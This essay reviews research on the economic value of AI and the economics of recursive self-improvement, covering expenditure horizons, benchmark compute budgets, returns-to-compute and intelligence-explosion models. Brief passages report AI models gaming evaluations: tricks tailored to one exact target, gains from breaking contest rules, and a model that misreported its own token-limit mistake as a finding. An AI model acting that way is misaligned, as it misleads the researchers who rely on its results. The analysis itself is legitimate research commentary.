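### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR (2026) measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed log-loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

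The estimate of human labor in this comparison is rough. Two leading contributors estimated that they spent about 140 hours on six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' accounts. This gave about 16 hours per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure leaves out most of the time that other researchers spent inventing the techniques.

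METR then let six models work alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. It spent up to $10,000 on each, mostly on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, though the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of those gains. Some of the rest came from tricks tailored to one exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before training ended.

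The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost 2.5 times less than METR's main estimate, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of 27 and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead. Both models made their larger gains too late to beat a person who charges $1,000. METR says the ranking is roughly preserved, which is fair because the $40 gap is small, but the horizon lengths mean little without the wage assumption.

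If a model beats a person for $1,000, a second $1,000 run won't double its gains. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly repeats the first one's search. The starting point also matters, because the March record already contained some improvements that AI had found, which probably shortened the horizons.

The experiment provides little evidence about the newest models because, as the news site The Decoder points out, METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. If a later model beats people at every budget, its expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR suggests using the ratio of human cost to model cost at a fixed score instead.

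### Inference budgets change benchmark scores

Ordinary benchmarks also limit how much compute a model can use, usually by capping tokens, turns or time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised that limit for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They let models submit answers repeatedly and summarise earlier work when it grew too long. The table gives the average gain on five of the benchmarks. The last column, calculated from their figures, adjusts for how far they raised each limit.

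| Benchmark | Token limit raised | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

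TerminalBench gains almost as much as FrontierMath per tenfold increase in the limit. Its total gain seems small because its limit rose by only 37%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from just 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

A low limit on inference compute can also hide differences between generations of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors, and most of the successors kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solve more tasks, and solve them more consistently, rather than solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. The returns to better training therefore look smaller under a low limit.

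The gains also depend on who checks the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even without feedback, the main scoring counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. A real user would have to pick out the correct submission, and paying someone to do so can cost more than the tokens.

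### When value rises faster or slower than capability

The cost of checking creates a threshold below which a model is worth nothing to a buyer. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, has a "try once, then fix" measure of cost, which METR describes in its note. An expert reviews the model's work and pays for a human fix if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* the cost of review, *H* the cost of human work and *w* the model's success rate, the expected cost is

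*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

The saving compared with using a person from the start is *wH* − *M* − *R*. Suppose the model costs $20, review $80 and human work $400.

| Success rate | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $460 | none |
| 25% | $400 | $0 |
| 50% | $300 | $100 |
| 75% | $200 | $200 |
| 100% | $100 | $300 |

Raising the success rate from 10% to 25% saves nothing, because a sensible buyer wouldn't use the model at either rate. Above 25%, each additional percentage point saves $4, so the saving doubles between 50% and 75%, although the success rate rises by only half. If the model becomes so reliable that nobody needs to review its work, the buyer saves another $80 at once.

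Replacing labour can have a similar effect. If a model does half the hours of work in a job, each remaining human hour produces twice as much. If it does 90%, each human hour produces ten times as much, and at 99%, a hundred times. The last nine percentage points bring as large a proportional gain as the first 90. But if 10% of the job is physical work or waiting for a customer's decision, the gain can't exceed tenfold, however capable the model becomes.

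Competition can also magnify small differences. In securities trading or a race for a patent, the owner of a slightly better model may win almost all of the reward. This can justify heavy spending by the owner, but everyone else may benefit little if the runner-up would have made the same discovery a week later.

In *Three Observations*, Altman estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, sellers' revenue from that level of AI falls unless people use it ten times as much each year. Prices fell much faster than that in his own example, where the price per token dropped 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But the price per token can fall faster than the price of a finished task, because reasoning models and agents use many more tokens.

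### How fast value must rise

Suppose capability *K* rises with compute *C* as *C*^*a*, and value *V* rises with capability as *K*^*b*. Substituting the first relation into the second gives

*V* ∝ (*C*^*a*)^*b* = *C*^(*ab*)

Returns to compute are constant if *ab* = 1, that is, if value rises as capability to the power 1/*a*. Returns diminish if the exponent is smaller and increase if it is larger. The table applies this condition to several of the elasticities given earlier.

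| Measure of capability | Elasticity *a* | Required exponent 1/*a* | Required rise in value when capability doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal of total loss (Kaplan's law) | 0.05 | 20 | 1 million-fold |
| Reciprocal of reducible loss (Hoffmann's law) | 0.154 | 6.5 | 90-fold |
| Time horizon with fixed methods | 0.454 | 2.2 | 4.6-fold |
| Playing strength in chess | 0.61 | 1.6 | 3.1-fold |
| Playing strength in Hex | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.7-fold |

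Value must grow by the same factor as compute, whether the exponent is 20 or 2.2. The last column only gives the increase in compute needed to double each measure, so an exponent of 20 is not necessarily harder to achieve than one of 2.2. Squaring the capability scale doubles *a* and halves *b*, which leaves their product unchanged. Anyone who can measure value directly can therefore calculate its returns to compute without choosing a capability scale.

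On a logarithmic scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, value must grow exponentially with the score to keep pace with compute. The Llama models gained about 9 index points from ten times the compute, so value would have to rise tenfold for every 9 points. If value only doubled every 9 points, it would still grow exponentially with the index, but its elasticity with respect to compute would be 0.30.

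Altman makes the stronger claims that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources and that its value rises faster than exponentially as intelligence increases. The first claim fits Elo ratings and capability indices but not time horizons, so it largely reflects the choice of unit. Together, the claims predict that a plot of value against resources, with both axes logarithmic, should keep getting steeper whatever unit we use for intelligence. Altman offers no data on value to support this.

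Ord's *Scaling Paradox*, a Forethought essay, calls the returns to scaling poor but accepts that financial returns could still rise faster than compute. Ord adds that this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

But investment can be worthwhile even when returns diminish. If the elasticity of value *V* with respect to compute is *e*, one more dollar of compute adds *e* × *V*/*C* dollars of value, where *C* is now total spending on compute. With an elasticity of 0.05 and value 100 times as large as spending, the next dollar returns $5. Altman sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. He could be right for a while even if value rises slowly, but *V*/*C* would then shrink as spending grows, and eventually the next dollar would return less than a dollar.

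### Experiments on workers

The most direct evidence on value and compute comes from experiments that give workers different models. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks averaging about 26 minutes. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 models. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

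Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and total earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 146%. The differences between models were much smaller. Tasks took about 8% less time with each year later that a model was released. They took about 6% less time with each tenfold increase in training compute, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (*p* ≈ 0.31).

Merali found clear returns to compute in the quality of work that models did alone, but none in the quality of work that people did with them. When the models did the written and analytical tasks alone, a tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by half a point, and the best models scored above 6. When people used the models, the average grade for the finished work, which is what an employer would see, stayed at about 4.35 regardless of compute. People improved the weaker models' drafts and made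 the strongest models' drafts worse.

Translators seem to have gained more. In an earlier experiment by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a tenfold increase in compute raised translators' earnings by $0.19 a minute, or 16% of the average. This estimate is also much more precise (*p* = 0.001).

These results correspond to elasticities of output per worker of about 0.03 for the professionals' speed and 0.06 for the translators' earnings. For returns to be constant through this channel alone, a worker's output would have to rise tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute. However, many people can share one model, so even a small elasticity can justify a large training run. Suppose workers who produce $1 trillion a year use a model that cost $1 billion to train. On Merali's estimate, a $10 billion successor would add about $63 billion a year. The next tenfold increase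 would cost another $90 billion and add about $67 billion a year, so it would take over a year to pay for itself.

Both experiments hold the task fixed, so they don't measure the value of work that weaker models couldn't do at all. The 2025 experiment also restricted people to a text chatbot with few tools. Gains were $0.34 a minute on tasks that required several steps in other software, compared with $1.58 on the rest. Today's agents might well change that result.

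Merali projects that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and by an average productivity gain of 175%. But the framework it uses is based on cost savings, which cannot exceed 100%. A 175% gain makes workers 2.75 times as productive, so they need 64% less time for the same work. Using 64% instead of 175% lowers the result to about 7%. Merali also assumes AI is profitable on every exposed task, but leaves out any effect of AI on scientific research, which could make the true gain larger.

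### Grading finished work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether models can deliver work that a client or employer would accept, using 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on Epoch AI's article about its own test, the best agent of 2025 automated 2.5% of this work and GPT-5 automated 1.7%, although GPT-5 scored 57 to 58% on a broad set of cognitive tests. Almost half of the failed projects were complete but below professional standard. These models are now old, and the large gap between GPT-5's two scores is more informative than its low score on the index.

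Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against the requirements for a human employee. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every result would still have needed revision or been rejected.

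They warn that 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements the models meet may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who missed the mistake would have been worse off than with no help.

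Epoch AI removed one basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. This supports the threshold account of value, since handing over the task became useful only once the model could do nearly all of it. Removing tasks also affects scores. If a test drops each task that models learn to do, its average can stay below 100% even as models take over more of the work.

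In the November round, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this work, these two models would therefore be of little value to someone who wants to hand over whole tasks, though they might still save time for someone willing to correct drafts.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the grading. GDPval selects its fields by their share of GDP, which suits a question about the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that this is a mistake for tracking frontier models, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that profit most from these models. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design and securities trading, and when it launched in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. A later comparison,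 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026), adds that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. A cheaper model would add value on those tasks, but a better one may not.

### Revenue, user benefit and GDP

Economic value can mean what sellers earn, what users gain beyond the price they pay, or what AI adds to national output. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose people use a model for a million tasks at $10 per task, and each task is worth $30 to them. The seller earns $10 million and users gain $20 million. A year later the price is $1 per task, and people also use the model for five million minor tasks worth $5 each. Revenue has fallen 40% to $6 million, but users' gains have more than doubled to $49 million.

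GDP matches neither figure. If households buy the tasks for their own use, GDP includes only what they pay, so the tasks' contribution falls from $10 million to $6 million. If companies buy them, the payments are a business cost, and GDP rises only to the extent that the companies produce more. Spending on a new data centre, except on imported equipment, adds to GDP during construction, even if the centre's models never save anyone an hour of work. An investment boom can therefore raise GDP long before productivity rises, or even if it never does.

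Revenue still matters most to a company deciding whether it can pay for its next training run. If revenue tripled in a year when training compute grew fivefold, its elasticity with respect to training compute would be ln 3 ÷ ln 5, or 0.68. But part of the extra revenue would come from running more copies of the model, which takes inference compute, and part from better products or more sales staff. Timing also affects the result, because a company trains models this year that it will sell next year. Revenue per unit of training compute would be only a fifth as high if this year's revenue were divided by this year's compute instead of last year's. The elasticity is the same either way as long as revenue and compute keep growing at steady rates.

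## Why research productivity governs self-improvement

Whether AI progress can feed on itself depends on how much AI research a model can do, rather than on whether it earns enough money to fund the next model. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system uses its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster hardware, which let it do more thinking, and it can then use that thinking to make further improvements.

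Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron can set off reactions that release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons per neutron is called *k*. The reaction levels off if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first human-made reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, so the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*.

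In Yudkowsky's pessimistic case, an amount of work *w* improves the system by only log(*w*). With natural logarithms, 100 units of work produce a gain of 4.605. Reinvesting the gain by adding it to the original 100 units raises it to 4.650, then to 4.651, and progress stops. But this addition makes sense only if both quantities are amounts of research work. A gain in Elo points or benchmark accuracy would first have to be converted into research work.

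The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent systems will be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, without accounting for how intelligence translates into design ability. His example was Alan Turing, whose small advantage in intelligence over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet much worse at designing computers. If so, researchers should measure the ability to design better AI, because general intelligence is an unreliable proxy for it.

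Test scores can mislead in the same way. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains had to shrink eventually, however much the models were contributing to research. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) nevertheless argues against self-improvement on the grounds that these gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

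*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of capability scale needn't matter. In its model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to capability. As with economic value, squaring the capability scale doubles the first elasticity and halves the second, so their product stays the same.

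Only abilities that help with AI research enter this product. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Algorithmic progress could accelerate without the wider economy, or scores on tests of other skills, doing the same.

### Felten's equation on two scales

Felten's 2018 post for Princeton CITP put the pessimistic case into an equation. If designing machines is like chess, the rate of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of current intelligence *I*. With the constant set to 1,

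d*I*/d*t* = ln *I*

Intelligence then grows roughly as *t* ln *t*, barely faster than a straight line. Now measure the same machines by *J* = e^*I*, the kind of change that turns Elo into ExpElo. The chain rule gives

d*J*/d*t* = e^*I* × d*I*/d*t* = *J* ln *I* = *J* ln ln *J*

An exponential has a constant growth rate. The growth rate of *J* is ln ln *J*, which keeps rising, so *J* grows faster than any exponential.

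| Time | *I* | Increase in *I* per unit of time | Growth in *J* per unit of time, at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.3 | 10-fold |
| 24 | 100 | 4.6 | 100-fold |
| 171 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000-fold |

Felten used the first scale to argue that there would be no intelligence explosion, but someone using the second could describe the same machines as undergoing one.

Intelligence never becomes infinite in finite time on either scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives a general test. If d*I*/d*t* = *f*(*I*), each small step d*I* takes a time of d*I*/*f*(*I*), and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time intelligence takes to become infinite. For Felten's equation, the sum is the integral of 1/ln *I*, which has no finite limit. Switching to *J* gives the same integral, because relabelling the machines doesn't change the dates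 on which they arrive.

Ord concludes that a change of scale can't create or remove infinite growth if both measures rise without limit together, though it can change whether growth is faster than exponential. Accuracy doesn't meet this condition because it can't exceed 100%. If a system becomes perfectly reliable next March, its average time between failures becomes infinite that month, while its accuracy only reaches 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could also become infinite this way without the system being as intelligent as a person.

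Infinite growth is unlikely on any open-ended scale because each round of improvement takes time. Ord shows that if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. But progress could still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times faster, developers would build in one year the models that would otherwise have taken ten. This speed-up is the same on every capability scale because it compares when the same models appear.

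### When research pays for more research

The standard model of such a loop comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much is gained by having more researchers work at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. A positive *β* means that improvements get harder to find, as in the time-horizon model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which used a version of this equation.

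Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *δR*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If research input grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows *λ*/*β* times as fast, as in that model. This ratio, usually called *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, doubling efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), which rises with *A* if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* exceeds 1. If *r* is 2, one doubling of the workforce leads to two doublings of efficiency, and so to two more doublings of the workforce. If *r* is 0.5, one doubling of the workforce leads to only half a doubling of efficiency, and progress slows.

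In a worked example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages earlier estimates from three areas of AI research to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, efficiency is growing ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

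By the same arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the equation breaks down at extremes, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed.

*r* determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.36, *r* is still about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up takes nearly four years instead of 17 months. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. The central values for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, and two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the returns to software research may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

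### Efficiency as a unit of progress

Much of the dispute over capability scales doesn't affect efficiency, because efficiency is measured in compute saved at equal performance. Like effective compute, it stays the same when someone relabels the scores.

Efficiency is also a natural unit for the feedback loop, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number a developer can run. If progress were measured by *B* = *A*² instead, each doubling of research would produce twice as many doublings of *B*, but each doubling of *B* would add only half a doubling of AI researchers. The threshold for acceleration would also double, from 1 to 2, so the prediction would stay the same. Tadepalli (2026) makes the general point in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of technology "has no natural units", but that the returns that determine whether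 growth accelerates can be estimated without choosing any.

A single value of *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research staff, is meaningful only if better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, which suggests that they don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Tadepalli estimates that research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these figures gives an *r* of about 0.5 at small scale and 1.1 at the frontier. Whether self-improvement seems to sustain itself or die out therefore depends on the size of the models compared.

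Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates are probably biased upwards, because they come from years when compute was growing rapidly and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. In a loop driven by software alone, compute would be fixed.

The choice of test also matters, even though the scale of its scores doesn't. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level and the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall, but it can't explain the hundredfold difference between the slowest and fastest rates.

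Most estimates of *r* use savings in training compute, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on inference compute. Tadepalli's main source measures inference efficiency directly, using the prices of openly available models. The compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell about 3.2-fold a year. Because this estimate comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three training-based estimates, which lowers the figure to 2.5-fold. The resulting *r* is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

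### Experiments need compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips. The simple model omits this constraint and assumes that more researchers are enough to speed up research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for fixed compute, and the condition is still that *r* exceeds 1. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs carry equal weight, *r* must exceed 2. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if each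 discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. They also measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,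 which would mean no substitution at all.

The unit used for an input can change the forecast as much as the unit used for capability, and the data can't settle which input unit is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

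Researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, as they do with scaling laws, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this ability doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion if it stays fixed. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn about frontier models from ever smaller experiments.

Better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a developer stops making its largest models more capable and instead trains models of the same ability with less and less compute. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, so neither limits the other, and the condition is again that *r* exceeds 1. This requires the same improvements to make both training and inference more efficient, which may not happen. In practice, compute would probably also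 keep growing, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the assumption of fixed compute as conservative.

### Can more researchers make up for worse ones?

The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This seems implausible, and many copies of a weak AI researcher may also fail to match a strong researcher.

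Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Greater efficiency increases the AI labour available for the first group, while greater capability shrinks the second. If only efficiency improves, the human-only tasks become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both exceed 1.

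To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths. If long tasks become rarer at a steady rate, each doubling of the horizon automates the same share of the remaining human work, about 60% in the main estimate. This result also doesn't depend on the unit of task length. Replacing minutes with their squares, for example, would double the horizon's growth rate but halve the rate at which longer tasks become rarer, and the two changes would cancel.

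The main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both estimates exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was lower than capability in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The capability figure deserves particular caution because the spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks that METR selected for testing AI agents. Real AI research may contain a larger share of very long projects. If the spread is set to the low end of Tadepalli's range and the other inputs are unchanged, the returns on capability fall from 3.45 to about 1.4.

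*Rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces a reply to Thorstad co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought. A commenter objected to its assumption that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, citing OpenAI's finding that accuracy rises linearly only with exponentially more compute. The poster answered that extra copies of an AI researcher would work on different tasks, while the accuracy curve shows what happens when a model uses more compute on the same tasks. That seems right, which makes this another case where a benchmark curve measures the wrong quantity.

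The author also argued that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that hiring more humans lowers average quality because the best people are already taken. The commenter replied, more persuasively, that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share that engineer's blind spots. In the standard model, this is a dispute about *λ*. Existing estimates of *λ* come from human researchers with different backgrounds, so they may be too high for identical copies. If *λ* were half as large for copies, *r* would be too, and most of the central estimates of *r* would fall below 1.

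Chan and colleagues note that quality could also have the opposite effect. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, a model that reaches a genius's level adds more to research than a count of copies would suggest.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues that the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion needs unusually strong evidence, because it requires rapid growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

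Good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

Falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, and the standard model already includes it in *β*. Research increased 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, over 43 years in which transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That gives an *r* of about 5, which is more than high enough that progress would have sped up if chips had been able to do all the research on better chips. This figure counts spending on equipment as well as labour, so the value for labour alone would be lower, and each new generation of chips also needs new factories.

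Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If even a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the total gain is limited to tenfold. Tadepalli's model includes this limit, and its outcome depends on whether the part that AI can't do shrinks quickly enough. That depends on future automation, for which past data are a weak guide.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, and invites anyone who disagrees to name a plausible metric that has grown exponentially. Software efficiency has, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Ord therefore says that the standard model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. Thorstad's argument still counts against claims that intelligence itself would explode, but the feedback loop requires only a growing supply of useful research.

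Thorstad's remaining objection is that accelerating growth may not last long. A 1960 model fitted to accelerating world population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Ord adds that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

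The remaining room for improvement therefore matters as much as the current value of *r*. In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency has to rise about 360-fold before it grows ten times as fast as today. If software could become only 100 times more efficient, growth would peak at about six times today's rate, even with *r* staying at 1.4 until that limit.

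## Measurements of AI research productivity

Most estimates of *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles, are above 1, but they are so uncertain that they fit both an accelerating feedback loop and one that dies out. More data of the same kind may not help much, because the speed of the loop depends on both *λ* and *β*, and when research input and efficiency both grow steadily, we can estimate only the ratio *λ*/*β* from their growth rates.

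The estimates also come from years when people did nearly all the research, so they don't measure how much today's AI systems contribute. The evidence on that contribution ranges from artificial tasks to an AI company's internal records.

### Research tasks with a fixed target

Research is easiest to score when the researcher is given the goal. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks by Wijk and colleagues, compares agents with human experts. METR cites it as an example of people overtaking agents when both have more time, so a short test can overstate how well an agent would do on a weeks-long project.

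Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The newer model's speedup is about 17 times larger than the older model's, but the share of running time removed rose only from 67% to 98%. Neither figure measures how much sooner Anthropic will finish its next model, because this kind of optimisation is only a small part of that work.

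Agents have also done well on the less routine problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

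The AI company Prime Intellect tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, without internet access, on an optimisation contest. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method.

### Developers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR measured how AI affected experienced open-source developers doing their ordinary work. It randomly assigned their tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

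A second experiment began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. This time, AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result was statistically significant. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some participants held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

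This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's work by three quarters and does nothing for the other half. The whole workload then takes 37.5% less time, a 1.6x speed-up. If the developer submits only tasks from the second half, the experiment will show no speed-up. Agents also make time per task a poor measure, because a developer can run several agents at once.

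### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to beat a strong existing method. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access.

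On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and left out gains that came from breaking the rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

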